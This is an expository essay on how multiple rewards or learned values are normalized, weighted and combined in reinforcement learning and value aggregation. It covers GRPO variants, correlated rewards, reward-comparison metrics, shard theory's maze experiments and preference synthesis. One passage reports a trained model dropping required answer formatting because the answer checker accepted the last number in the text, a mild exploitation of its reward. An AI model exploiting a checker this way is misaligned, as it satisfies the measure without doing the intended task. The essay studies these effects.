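Robot engineers sometimes have a good reason not to equalize rewards. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, trained simulated robots on many rewards at once, such as a reward for running at the right speed and a penalty for using too much force. They computed a separate advantage for each reward, subtracted its mean, and divided all of the advantages by the same number, the standard deviation of their sum:

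Âₖ = (Aₖ − mean of Aₖ) / (standard deviation of A₁ + A₂ + …)

The combined advantage has a variance of 1, which keeps training stable, but a reward that varied ten times as much as another before this step still does afterwards. Munn and colleagues chose this formula because standardizing each advantage separately "would eliminate their relative scale", which is a reason to avoid separate standardization only if the relative scale is meaningful.

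In robotics, the relative sizes of rewards are often meaningful because engineers choose them. Suppose an engineer multiplies the penalty for force by 0.01 so that it discourages waste without stopping the robot from running. Normalizing each reward separately would cancel the 0.01. The engineer would have to restore the intended balance with a weight applied after normalization, and its effect would change whenever the standard deviations did.

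The ratios mean much less when the rewards come from unrelated sources, like the readability formula and the translation score, because nobody chose the size of one with the other in mind. Ichihara and colleagues see a limit to their own method for a similar reason. They weighted the normalized rewards equally, and they warn that this can be a mistake if some aims matter more than others, as safety might matter more than style, or if some reward models are less reliable.

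Giving conflicting rewards equal influence can leave a model's scores almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama on a general reward that favours long answers and a second reward for matching the length of a reference answer. With separate normalization, the general score rose only from 5.26 to 5.28, and the length score stayed at about 0.42. GRPO raised the general score to 5.56 but lowered the length score to 0.37. The researchers call staying near the starting point the best behaviour when both rewards matter and conflict, but an engineer who cared more about the general reward could reasonably prefer GRPO's result.

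Munn and colleagues report an average improvement of 4.6% over a standard algorithm on 13 robot tasks, but this doesn't settle whether preserving the ratios is better, because the standard algorithm also preserves them by adding the rewards before normalizing. The main difference is that their algorithm gives some rewards priority. If an adjustment to reduce the penalties conflicts with one to help the robot complete its task, their algorithm removes the conflicting part of the penalty adjustment. This makes the task more important without changing the scale of any reward.

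### Rewards and learned values

All of these experiments measure how well the trained models do on the tasks that their training rewards cover, such as solving problems or keeping answers short. They don't measure how strongly a trained model values brevity compared with correctness, or whether it has separate values for the two.

The size of a reward's contribution to training is not a good substitute for that measurement, because a tendency can persist after the reward that produced it has stopped affecting training. In the mathematics runs by Liu and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to keep nearly all its answers within the length limit in about 100 steps. Once every answer in a group earns the length reward, that reward contributes nothing to the differences in advantage, whether the engineer normalizes before or after adding the rewards, but the model still keeps its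 answers short.

A more direct test would be to train several copies of the same model on the same rewards, scaled differently for each copy. After training, researchers would compare the copies' choices in new situations where honesty and helpfulness conflict. If the rate at which the copies traded one for the other varied with the scales used in training, that would be evidence that reward scaling affects the relative strength of learned values.

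## Values that overlap or can be split

Range and variance normalization give every value on the list the same spread, so the result depends on how many values the list contains. Suppose somebody lists the adviser's helpfulness twice, as "being useful" and "giving good service", so that she has three values in total. Every reply scores the same on both versions of helpfulness. After range normalization, reply A totals 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 and reply B totals 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.0, so the adviser picks reply B, the useful falsehood. With helpfulness listed once, A won by 1.1 to 1.0.

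Listing a value twice has the same effect as doubling its weight, and this reverses several other results for the adviser. If helpfulness appears twice, range normalization and mean-to-best scaling switch from A to B. If honesty appears twice, variance normalization, the mean absolute difference, the median rule and worst-to-mean scaling switch from B to A.

People who build indices to rank countries face the same problem. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns that if all indicators have equal weight, a topic with many indicators counts for more than a topic with few. If two indicators with weights w₁ and w₂ are perfectly correlated, whatever they both measure has a weight of w₁ + w₂. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, measured how strongly existing indices depend on each of their variables. The results rarely matched the official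 weights, because the variables were correlated and some varied more than others.

### Dividing a value and its weight

Credences prevent this problem in the theory of moral uncertainty. *Moral Uncertainty* describes a person who can kill one person to save ten. She has a credence of 60% in utilitarianism, which permits the killing, and 40% in a view that forbids it. She then learns that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions, and gives each a credence of 30%. If she follows her most probable theory, she switches from killing to not killing. Maximizing expected choice-worthiness avoids the switch. If both versions assign the killing a choice-worthiness of x, they contribute 0.3x + 0.3x, which equals the original 0.6x.

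Learned values have no credences, so something else has to divide their weights when the values are split. A designer who notices that she has listed helpfulness twice can halve the weight of each copy, and A then wins again. But people may not make this adjustment reliably. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, studied how people's weights change when an objective is split into more detailed parts. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, report that earlier experiments suggested splitting an objective increases its weight. They object that those conclusions relied on averages over large groups, which tend towards equal weights and don't describe individuals.

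It is also unclear when two values are really one. *Moral Uncertainty* discusses a test for moral theories proposed by Gustafsson and Olle Torpman. Two theories are the same if a person is certain she will never face a situation in which they recommend different things. The corresponding test for component values would count the adviser's exact copies as one value. But if "being useful" and "giving good service" differed on one odd reply in a million, they would count as two values and together have nearly twice the influence of one.

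Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, worked out how to divide an agent's parts without changing the agent. They represent each part as a set of probabilities for outcomes, and define its utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it assigns. The utility of the whole agent is a weighted sum of these utilities, apart from a constant. Replacing one part with several smaller ones leaves the agent unchanged if two conditions hold:

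- The weights of the smaller parts add up to the weight of the original part.
- The smaller parts, combined in proportion to their weights, reproduce the original part.

Lee and colleagues also proved that any such agent can be divided into any number of different parts, from two upwards, so one can't tell from an agent's behaviour how many component values it has. They add that the parts in their model need not correspond to identifiable circuits in a trained network, where it is hard to separate one learned value from another.

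Their two conditions are no longer enough if somebody normalizes the smaller parts separately. Suppose the adviser's helpfulness score is the average of usefulness now and usefulness later:

| Reply | Useful now | Useful later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | −5 | 5 | 0 |

If each part has half the weight of helpfulness, the parts' raw scores add up to the original value. When helpfulness is a single value, B wins under variance normalization by 2.61 to 2.30. But each part has a standard deviation of 4.96, compared with 3.83 for their average. This is because C and E differ widely on each part, and these differences cancel in the average. Normalizing the parts separately therefore shrinks B's advantage in helpfulness, and A wins by 2.24 to 2.01.

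The adviser could avoid this by adding the parts first and normalizing their total, but someone would then have to decide which parts belong together. *Full toy model for preference learning* takes a similar approach with an imaginary robot that sorts objects into bins. It asks the robot about the same preference in several wordings and combines the answers into one average weight, so an extra wording doesn't make the preference count for more. The essay assumes that a machine-learning system would correctly recognize which differences between the questions don't matter, which is the hard part when values are similar but not identical.

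### Partial overlap

Most overlapping values are only partly alike. Suppose we have scaled every value to a standard deviation of 1, and let ρⱼₖ be the correlation between values j and k across the options. The correlation is 1 if one value is a stretched or shifted copy of the other, and −1 if they are exact opposites. The covariance of value k with the weighted total is

wₖ + (the sum of wⱼ·ρⱼₖ over all the other values j)

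A value's influence on the total therefore includes its own weight and a share of the weight of every value that correlates with it. For the adviser, the correlation between honesty and helpfulness is −0.41, so with weights of 1 each value has a covariance of 0.59 with the total. If helpfulness appears twice, its covariance rises to 1 + 1 − 0.41 = 1.59. The covariance of honesty falls to 1 − 0.41 − 0.41, or about 0.19, so the total barely follows honesty.

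Two values can be correlated without counting the same thing twice. If truthful medical advice also tends to be useful, honesty and helpfulness will be correlated, but an adviser that cares about both for their own sake has two reasons to prefer a truthful and useful reply. If the two scores instead come from two graders who both measure usefulness, adding them counts usefulness twice. In an example from the OECD handbook, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 across countries in 2003. The handbook points out that statistics alone can't show whether these are two measures of one thing or two different aspects of how firms adopt technology.

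Correlations also depend on the option set. Removing reply B from the adviser's list changes the correlation between honesty and helpfulness from −0.41 to exactly 0. The two copies of helpfulness, however, would have a correlation of 1 on any list of replies that differ in helpfulness.

### Removing the correlation before adding

Olaleye and colleagues tested a way to remove correlations between the rewards used to train a language model. Their method, WAS-PO, converts the normalized rewards into uncorrelated components (a step statisticians call whitening), keeping each component as close as possible to one of the original rewards. It then applies the weights to these components.

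Let Σ be the table of correlations between the rewards, with 1s on the diagonal, and let w be the list of weights. Olaleye and colleagues prove that simply adding the normalized rewards gives the uncorrelated components the weights

Σ^(1/2)·w

where Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric table that gives Σ when multiplied by itself. WAS-PO cancels this effect by multiplying the normalized rewards by the inverse of Σ^(1/2) before adding them.

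For example, suppose accuracy has a weight of 1.0, correct formatting has a weight of 0.3, and their correlation is 0.6. Ordinary addition gives the two components weights of about 1.04 and 0.60, so the formatting component counts twice as much as intended. WAS-PO restores the component weights to 1.0 and 0.3 by giving the accuracy reward a weight of 1.07 and the formatting reward a weight of −0.04. The formatting reward's weight is negative because the accuracy reward already contributes about 0.34 to the formatting component, more than the intended 0.3.

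Training then pushes the model to format its answers badly. If two rewards have weights a and b, with a larger than b, WAS-PO reverses the lighter reward when

ρ > 2ab / (a² + b²)

For weights of 1.0 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.6/1.09, or about 0.55. If the weights are equal, the threshold is 1, so no reversal occurs.

Olaleye and colleagues saw this reversal when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics. An answer could earn the formatting reward only if it was correct, so early in training the correlation between the formatting and accuracy rewards was about 0.98. Under WAS-PO, the average formatting reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.13 at step 500, while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81. Under GDPO, which doesn't remove correlations, both rewards rose to 0.86. The model could drop the required wording without losing accuracy because the program that checked its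 answers accepted the last number in the text. The correlation fell to about 0.41 by step 50, but WAS-PO used a slow-moving average of past correlations, so the reversal lasted longer.

A serious objection to whitening component values is that it can turn a positive weight negative. If an adviser gives honesty a lower weight than helpfulness and the two are highly correlated, whitening would make the adviser prefer the less honest of two equally helpful replies, even though it values honesty. Olaleye and colleagues warn of a similar danger in training, where the lower-weighted reward might be for safety. They advise against whitening a safety reward unless something prevents its weight from becoming negative.

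Whitening doesn't fully correct for duplicates either. If two nearly identical rewards each have a weight of 1 and are unrelated to the other rewards, together they count about 1.41 times as much as a single reward. One could instead choose weights that make each reward's covariance with the total equal its intended weight. Duplicates with equal weights would then together count exactly once, but reversals would begin at a lower correlation, anything above b/a, or 0.3 in the mathematics example. Olaleye and colleagues mention this alternative but don't pursue it.

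They also trained the model to call software tools, using two, three or four rewards. The training score in the table is the average weighted reward during training, which isn't comparable between rows. The accuracy score comes from 500 prompts that the model had not trained on.

| Rewards | Training score, GDPO | Training score, WAS-PO | Accuracy on new prompts, GDPO | Accuracy on new prompts, WAS-PO |
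|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| Three | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| Four | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

With three or four rewards, WAS-PO had a higher training score than GDPO in all ten pairs of runs, by almost 4% on average. These gains did not carry over to new prompts. The difference in accuracy with three rewards was small enough to be due to chance, and the accuracy figures for four rewards come from only two runs per method.

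Even the higher training scores may not be due to removing correlations, because WAS-PO also normalizes each reward across the whole batch of prompts, which GDPO doesn't. Olaleye and colleagues tested batch normalization without whitening only for two rewards, where the results weakly suggested that batch normalization caused WAS-PO's lower score. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the two changes for three or four rewards. WAS-PO also isn't designed to maximize the training score, which applies the chosen weights to the raw rewards, so a higher score doesn't show that WAS-PO applied the intended weights.

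Whether correlations need correcting depends on what the weights mean. Olaleye and colleagues say that no correction is needed if the weights apply to the raw rewards. Whitening is right only if the weights apply to the uncorrelated components. They prefer the second reading because a weight of 0.3 on length shouldn't grow just because longer answers tend to be more accurate. But for the adviser that cares about honesty and helpfulness for their own sake, the weights apply to the values themselves, so a correction would misrepresent what it cares about. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) leaves the relative weights unchanged and lets correlations affect only the size of each training adjustment.

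Olaleye and colleagues recommend merging near-duplicate rewards or leaving them unwhitened. Their experiments with three and four rewards included near-duplicates, so the gains in training score came from a setup they advise against.

### Popular values under the random dictator

Armstrong's random-dictator rule, whose benchmark is a lottery among the values, exaggerates the effect of duplicates. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, he worries that it counts popular values twice. Suppose value u has a weight of p and prefers option a, while value v has a weight of 1 − p and prefers option b. The dictator picks a with probability p, so the units are

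s_u = (1 − p)·[u(a) − u(b)]

s_v = p·[v(b) − v(a)]

A larger p shrinks the unit for u, which gives u more influence per point, and the weighted sum then multiplies that influence by p again. As a result, u counts p²/(1 − p)² times as much as v in the choice between a and b. With weights of 90% and 10%, the ratio is 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

The same thing happens if nine of ten equally weighted values agree and the tenth opposes them. For the adviser, listing helpfulness twice quadruples r from 1/9 to 4/9, whereas the rules that set each unit separately only double it. The tie between A and B becomes a win for B by 6.67 to 2.17.

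Armstrong considered some obvious repairs, but all of them made the result change abruptly in certain limiting cases. One repair is to leave the weights out of the final sum, because they already affect the units. The ratio for two values would then be 9 to 1, as intended. But if there were three values and two of them had about half the weight each, the third could still have as much influence as either of them with almost no weight. It would then lose all that influence at once when its weight reached zero. This repair also doesn't fix the case of the nine agreeing values, which would still outweigh the tenth by 81 to 1. Armstrong was unsure how serious the double counting is.

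One commenter proposed a stricter test for any method of combining values. If we divide the values into groups, combine each group and then combine the results, the final choice shouldn't depend on how we formed the groups. A weighted sum on fixed scales passes this test because the order of addition doesn't matter. Variance normalization can fail it if we rescale each group's total, since that total varies less when the values within the group conflict.

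## What fixes the scale of a learned value

A designer who writes an agent's values can also choose their units. If training formed the values instead, their relative strength may already be a fact about the agent that we need to discover. Evidence could come from the agent's choices or from its inner workings.

### What choices reveal

Suppose the adviser maximizes a weighted sum of honesty and helpfulness, and we know how its five replies score on both. Its choices between gambles then determine r, the ratio w/s for helpfulness divided by the ratio w/s for honesty. Up to a common factor, reply A totals 1 + r, reply B totals 10r, and the useless falsehood E totals 0. We can offer the adviser either A for certain or a gamble that leads to B with probability p and to E otherwise, and vary p until it is indifferent:

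1 + r = p·10r, so r = 1/(10p − 1)

We can find r from the value of p at which the adviser is indifferent, without a normalization rule. For example, r is 1 if that value is 0.2 and 1/4 if it is 0.5.

We do need to know what the component values are, and with learned values we usually don't. The same choices determine the adviser's total utility, except for its unit and zero point, but we can divide that total in many ways. Adding any set of numbers to one component and subtracting them from the other leaves the total unchanged. For example, the raw sum of honesty and helpfulness is also the sum of two quite different values, P and Q:

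| Reply | Honesty | Helpfulness | P | Q | Total of either pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adviser with the values P and Q would make the same choices as one with honesty and helpfulness, even between gambles. But if we normalize by range before summing, A scores 1.1 and B scores 1.0 under honesty and helpfulness, while A scores 0.5 and B scores 2.0 under P and Q. Someone who infers the components from behaviour and then normalizes them could therefore reach either recommendation, and watching more choices between these replies wouldn't help.

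The same difficulty arises in reward learning, where an algorithm infers a reward function from demonstrations or from comparisons that people make. A reward function gives a number to each step an agent takes, and the agent's utility for a course of action is the total of these numbers, with later ones counting for less. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited data of various kinds would reveal about a single reward function. Apart from a change of scale, two kinds of change often go undetected:

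- **Potential shaping** pays the agent a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the agent leaves. If Φ(s) is the bonus for state s, and γ is the factor by which rewards shrink with each step of delay, the reward for moving from s to s′ rises by γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s). In the long run these payments cancel, apart from an amount that depends only on the starting state.
- **Redistribution** moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. If a treatment is equally likely to bring a cure or partial relief, rewards of 10 and 0 have the same average as rewards of 5 and 5.

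| Data | Fixes the scale? | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| How an agent acts if it always acts optimally | No | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| How an agent acts if its errors follow a known formula | Yes | Shaping and redistribution |
| Error-free preferences between gambles on whole courses of action | No | Shaping that treats all starting states alike, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
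| Comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, with errors that follow a known formula | Yes | Rewards for impossible steps |

A person's errors help us learn the scale of their values. The formula works like the Bradley–Terry formula for reward models, so we can infer the size of the difference between two options from the error rate. If the person never made errors, we would learn only which option was better.

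But the formula contains a number, β, that sets how sensitive the errors are to differences in reward. If we double all the rewards and halve β, every choice has the same probability as before. The data fix the scale only because the researcher has assumed a value for β. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors, and that real people's errors are unlikely to take that form. Even if the formula is correct, it sets the scale of the agent's total reward and doesn't divide that total into component values.

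Redistribution also makes it risky to reuse a scale in a new setting. Suppose we infer someone's values from their choices of treatment, and then the treatment that was equally likely to bring a cure or partial relief starts always bringing a cure. Both reward functions fitted the earlier choices, but the treatment is now worth 10 under one and 5 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the new setting differs from the old one in enough places, data that leave redistribution open barely constrain the reward there. They suggest collecting data from several environments, which would rule out some of the candidate reward functions.

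### Comparing rewards by removing their scale

The scale of a reward function is often arbitrary, so researchers remove it before comparing two reward functions, for example to check whether a learned reward is close to the one its designers intended. Measuring the distance between the raw numbers would be misleading. Multiplying every reward by 100 produces a function that is far from the original but leads to the same choices. When the rewards are tiny, a function is very close to its own negative, even though the two lead to opposite choices.

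Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first converts each reward function to a standard form in which potential shaping makes no difference. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a chosen set of steps, the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance between 0 and 1:

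distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

A correlation subtracts each reward's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so EPIC includes a form of variance normalization. If we treat the adviser's two values as rewards for five equally likely replies, their correlation of −0.41 gives an EPIC distance of 0.84, which doesn't change if we multiply helpfulness by 100.

The coverage distribution plays the role that the option set plays in variance normalization. Gleave and colleagues recommend that it cover all realistic steps. They found that EPIC gave similar results for a range of distributions, whereas the two alternatives to EPIC they tested did not. They also proved that a small EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much an agent can lose by optimizing one instead of the other, provided that the distribution covers the steps such an agent would take. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition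 Sparsity* (2025) keeps the requirement that rewards leading to the same optimal policies should count as equivalent even if their numbers differ.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) generalized this approach. Its method, STAndardised Reward Comparison, removes redistribution as well as shaping from each reward, divides the result by a measure of its size, and computes the distance between the two results. This distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Many measures of size are allowed, including the expected total reward of the best policy minus that of the worst, which is range normalization over policies, as in Armstrong's version.

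The range also appears in their main guarantee. Let J₁(π) be the expected total of reward R₁ under policy π, and suppose an agent switches from one policy to another that reward R₂ ranks at least as high. Measured by R₁, the agent can lose at most

U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant. A small distance therefore means that optimizing the wrong reward costs only a small share of the range. They also proved the converse, that if the distance is large, some such switch will cost a large share. EPIC has no guarantee of this form, because its bound depends on the size of the reward numbers and not on the range of what policies can achieve.

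Skalse and colleagues tested 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small, randomly generated environments. They measured how well each distance predicted the loss from optimizing the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance that used the same kind of norm. Using a norm based on absolute values instead of squares raised the STARC distance's correlation to 0.873. The choice of norm mattered much more for distances that kept EPIC's first step, where one choice of norms based on the largest entry lowered the correlation to 0.052.

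These methods don't provide a way to add two values. They normalize to ignore scale, since the scale of a single reward function doesn't affect which policies it favours, whereas the relative scale of the components does matter in a sum. The STARC guarantee holds for every permitted measure of size because any two agree to within a constant factor, which U can absorb. In a sum, a constant factor can change the result. For the adviser, the values of r under range and variance normalization differ by a factor of less than 1.3, but that is enough to change its reply.

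### A common unit inside the network

A network that selects actions usually gives each possible action a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

P(a) = e^z(a) / (the sum of e^z over all actions)

The odds of action x against action y are then e raised to the difference between their scores. An advantage of one point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, as it does in the Bradley–Terry formula for reward models. Now suppose each learned value adds its own contribution to the score:

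z(a) = c₁(a) + c₂(a) + …

All the contributions are then in the same unit, the log-odds of an action. The network adds them before it selects an action, so nobody had to choose this unit to make the values comparable.

For example, suppose honesty contributes 2 points more to reply A than to reply B, and helpfulness contributes 3 points more to B than to A. If these are the only two replies, B is 1 point ahead and the adviser gives it 73% of the time. Without honesty's contribution, it would give B 95% of the time, and without helpfulness's contribution, 12%. A researcher could test these predictions by switching off each contribution in turn.

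Normalizing by range over these two replies would change the adviser's behavior, because each value would contribute 1 point and the adviser would give each reply half the time. Multiplying one value's contribution by a positive number changes what the network does, whereas rescaling a utility function considered on its own only changes its unit. The network contains only the contributions, so there is also no separate weight and unit to find. Adding a constant to one value's contribution to every action still has no effect. Engineers divide all the scores by a number called the sampling temperature to make a model's choices more or less predictable. Changing the temperature doesn't affect how the values compare. For example, halving it turns contributions of 2 and 3 into 4 and 6, which have the same ratio.

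This argument relies on the contributions really adding up. Suppose a researcher can remove honesty, helpfulness or both, and measures B's advantage over A each time:

| Values left in place | B's advantage if contributions add | B's advantage if they interact |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Helpfulness only | 3 | 3 |
| Honesty only | −2 | −2 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 |

In the first column of results, honesty reduces B's advantage by 2 points whether or not helpfulness is present. In the second, it reduces it by 2 points if helpfulness is present and 3 if it isn't, so honesty has no single strength. Shard theory predicts loosely connected circuits that compete to influence the output, but training might instead adjust one tightly connected circuit in which no part belongs to a particular value. The evidence is mixed. Features in some image-recognition networks depend on many earlier features,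 but researchers have isolated a few fairly independent circuits for specific tasks in language models.

A contribution that is additive in log-odds may still not be a utility, because it also reflects what the network predicts. If the adviser becomes less sure that B will help the client, helpfulness might contribute 1.5 points to B instead of 3, although the adviser cares about helping as much as before. To separate how much the adviser cares from what it predicts, a researcher would have to vary the chance of success while keeping the outcome fixed. If halving the chance halved the contribution, and similar tests gave similar results, the contribution would behave like an expected utility. A contribution produced by habit might not change with the chance of success at all.

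### Evidence from a maze and from language models

In 2023, researchers working on shard theory looked inside a network that guides a simulated mouse through a maze. Another team had trained the network with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right during training. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed towards the top right instead.

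The researchers recorded the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally) about halfway through its layers, once with the cheese in the maze and once without it. They called the difference the "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector at every step, the mouse ignored the cheese most of the time and usually headed towards the top right. They had computed the vector only at the mouse's starting position, so subtracting it elsewhere didn't simply recreate the activations of a maze without cheese.

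This is good evidence that attraction to cheese was partly separable from the network's other tendencies, since the researchers weakened it without retraining. It is weaker evidence that the tendencies contribute additively, because several layers lie between the place where the researchers subtracted the vector and the final scores, and those layers can combine their inputs nonlinearly. One could test additivity by subtracting a quarter, a half and three quarters of the vector and checking whether the log-odds of moving towards the cheese fall in proportion.

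The researchers also used 8,000 random mazes to work out what makes the mouse choose the cheese when the path to it and the path to the top right diverge. Their statistical model correctly predicted the outcome in 83.3% of 2,000 further mazes, compared with 69.1% for always predicting that the mouse would get the cheese. The mouse was less likely to get the cheese if the path to it was long, if it was far away in a straight line, or if it was far from the top right. A fourth factor, the mouse's distance from the top right, had the opposite effect from what they expected.

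In a more thorough analysis, Peli and Alex, two of the researchers, found strong evidence for effects of path length and of the cheese's distance from the top right. They found weak evidence for an effect of straight-line distance, and the puzzling fourth effect was a statistical artifact.

How strongly the cheese attracts the mouse therefore depends on where the cheese is. In shard theory's terms, the cheese-shard is more active when the cheese is near the top right, where the network earned its rewards in training. A single number for how much the network "values cheese" would not capture this variation. The researchers also came to doubt that the mouse has only two goals, because it sometimes settles well below the top-right region.

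Critics on the forum where this work appeared thought the conflict might be a product of the narrow training. They expected that the mouse would nearly always find the cheese if the cheese had appeared in varied places during training. One of them also predicted that as networks improve, it will become more accurate to describe the network as simply seeking cheese than to describe it in terms of shards. If so, the relative scale of learned values may matter less for more capable agents, because the values will already have merged or one will have taken over.

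Research on language models offers some support for the idea that values merge. *Utility Engineering* (2025) examined models' choices across many scenarios and tested whether their stated preferences fit one consistent utility function. It reports that more capable models had more coherent preferences. The paper proposes research on utility analysis, which examines the structure and content of a model's utility function, and utility control, which tries to change it.

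A total utility function of this kind would imply exchange rates between the outcome features a researcher chose to measure. Suppose a fitted utility function rose by 2 points when a reply was honest and by 0.5 for each point of helpfulness. Honesty would then be worth 4 points of helpfulness, whatever the unit of utility, and r would be 0.25, so the adviser would give the useful falsehood B. But the researcher would have assumed that honesty and helpfulness were the relevant features, and P and Q would fit the same choices equally well. Stated preferences may also differ from what a model does when it acts. The increase in coherence is therefore evidence about the total, but it does not show whether separate values in the model produce that total.

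### Strength and importance

Even if a researcher found additive contributions and measured them all in log-odds, one could object that these numbers reflect the history of training rather than how much each value matters.

Policy-gradient training, the family of methods to which GRPO belongs, shows how this can happen. In the simplest case, where each action has its own score, a sampled action's score changes by

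learning rate × advantage × (1 − P(a))

The last factor makes the change small once an action is already likely. At a probability of 50%, the change is 50 times as large as at 99%. Suppose two tendencies earn the same reward and training continues until each prevails 99% of the time. This requires a lead of about 4.6 points, because e^4.6 is about 99. If the first tendency has no competing habit to overcome, it has to contribute 4.6 points. If the second has to overcome a habit that started 5 points ahead, it has to contribute 9.6. The second ends up about twice as strong, although nobody intended it to matter more. This would happen even if every reward in training had the same scale.

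People also distinguish between what moves them and what they care about. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Quintin Pope, one of the founders of shard theory, said that values differ from other learned tendencies mainly in whether other people approve of them and whether the person endorses them on reflection. Someone who programs better in Python than in JavaScript may want to remain a good person, but would happily take a pill that improved her JavaScript beyond her Python. Pope also mentioned the desire to save effort, which shapes many plans but which people tend not to present as central to who they are.

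On this view, a strong desire to save effort could decide most of someone's choices without being important to her. But endorsement is also learned. Pope describes learned preferences about preferences, which a mind can apply to itself. A researcher could therefore measure, again in log-odds, how strongly an agent favours keeping or changing each of its values when it has the chance. This would measure something closer to importance, though the objection would still partly apply because endorsement also depends on training.

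Experiments on human learning give another reason not to treat a learned scale as the right one. Bavard and Palminteri (2023) studied how people rescale the values they learn to the range of rewards in each context. Such rescaling can cause errors when people later compare options from different contexts. To see why, suppose someone learns about two options that pay £10 and £2, and separately about two that pay £1 and 20p. Full range normalization within each pair gives these values:

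| Option | Context | Payment | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | High stakes | £10.00 | 1 |
| Second | High stakes | £2.00 | 0 |
| Third | Low stakes | £1.00 | 1 |
| Fourth | Low stakes | £0.20 | 0 |

Within each pair, the learned values lead to the right choice. But if she later chooses between the second option and the third, she takes £1 instead of £2. If she rescales only partly, the error may disappear. Suppose her learned value is a weighted average of this normalized score, with weight q, and the payment in units of £10, with weight 1 − q. The third option is then worth q + 0.1(1 − q) and the second is worth 0.2(1 − q), so she makes the error if q is above 1/11, or about 9%.

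Here the learner does the narrow normalization herself. This makes small differences easier to notice when little is at stake, but it discards information about which contexts have higher stakes. The scale of each learned value is a psychological fact about her that researchers can try to measure, but it is a poor guide to what she should choose, because she herself prefers £2 to £1. In this example, money is an outside standard that shows which learned value is wrong, but there is no such standard for honesty and helpfulness.

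### Merging values into one utility function

An agent that can reflect on its values and modify itself may want to replace competing influences with a single utility function. A proponent of shard theory gives the example of an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. Daydreaming about dogs while at work makes the agent worse at getting both, so it would do better by both values if it stopped.

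The existing strengths of this agent's values may not determine how to combine them, because those strengths can vary between situations. If the value for dogs has most of the influence in some situations and the value for diamonds has most in others, both can do worse than they would with fixed weights, as honesty and helpfulness did when their weights varied between contexts.

The agent can correct this by giving dogs the same share of the weight everywhere. But many different fixed shares could leave both values better off, and a share of 30% could have very different results from a share of 70%, so the agent still needs a way to choose one. It could average its values' current strengths, bargain from them, or use one of the normalization rules. The proponent expects the present values to reject any utility function with foreseeably bad results, which would narrow the choice. A critic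 replied that these values might make a mistake, since individual shards may not be very intelligent.

Armstrong has proposed a procedure for combining one person's values so that an AI system could act on them. Behaviour alone can't establish the preferences of someone who may be irrational, even if we favour simple explanations, so he looks for preferences in people's mental models. A partial preference compares two imagined situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor, and its weight is how intensely the person feels it. The procedure uses brief hypothetical questions that disturb the person's thinking as little as possible, groups similar answers and extends them to all situations. It then normalizes the resulting preferences and adds them according to their weights.

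Armstrong suggests that the scale might come from general principles or from mental models in which the person trades one preference off against another. He thinks the person's own mental exchange rate should ultimately set the scale. A general rule is then needed only for comparisons on which she has no settled view.

One of his examples shows how much the rule can matter in those cases. Someone thinks that a world of 100 people is better the more of them smile, but also that it becomes creepy if more than 94 do. Each additional smile adds 2 points to the first preference, and each smile beyond 94 takes 2 points off the second. Armstrong uses mean-to-best scaling here and says that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. The other rules give different units:

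| Scale | Unit for smiles | Unit for creepiness | Weight creepiness needs, relative to smiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Range | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| Standard deviation | 58.3 | 1.85 | 3.2% |
| Mean to best | 100 | 0.42 | 0.4% |

The best world has 94 people smiling if creepiness has more than the weight in the last column, and all 100 smiling if it has less. A person who feels the second preference only 1% as intensely as the first would get 94 smiles under mean-to-best scaling and 100 under the other rules. Her feelings about smiles don't settle which result is right unless they include a view on how many smiles are worth giving up to avoid creepiness.

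The imaginary robot in *Full toy model for preference learning* has such gaps in its preferences. It prefers some positions on a conveyor belt to others, but for one of the two kinds of object it sorts, it has no preference between the belt and anywhere else. The procedure fills this gap by giving positions on and off the belt the same average utility. Some positions on the belt therefore get a positive utility, even though common sense suggests that being on the belt is never good.

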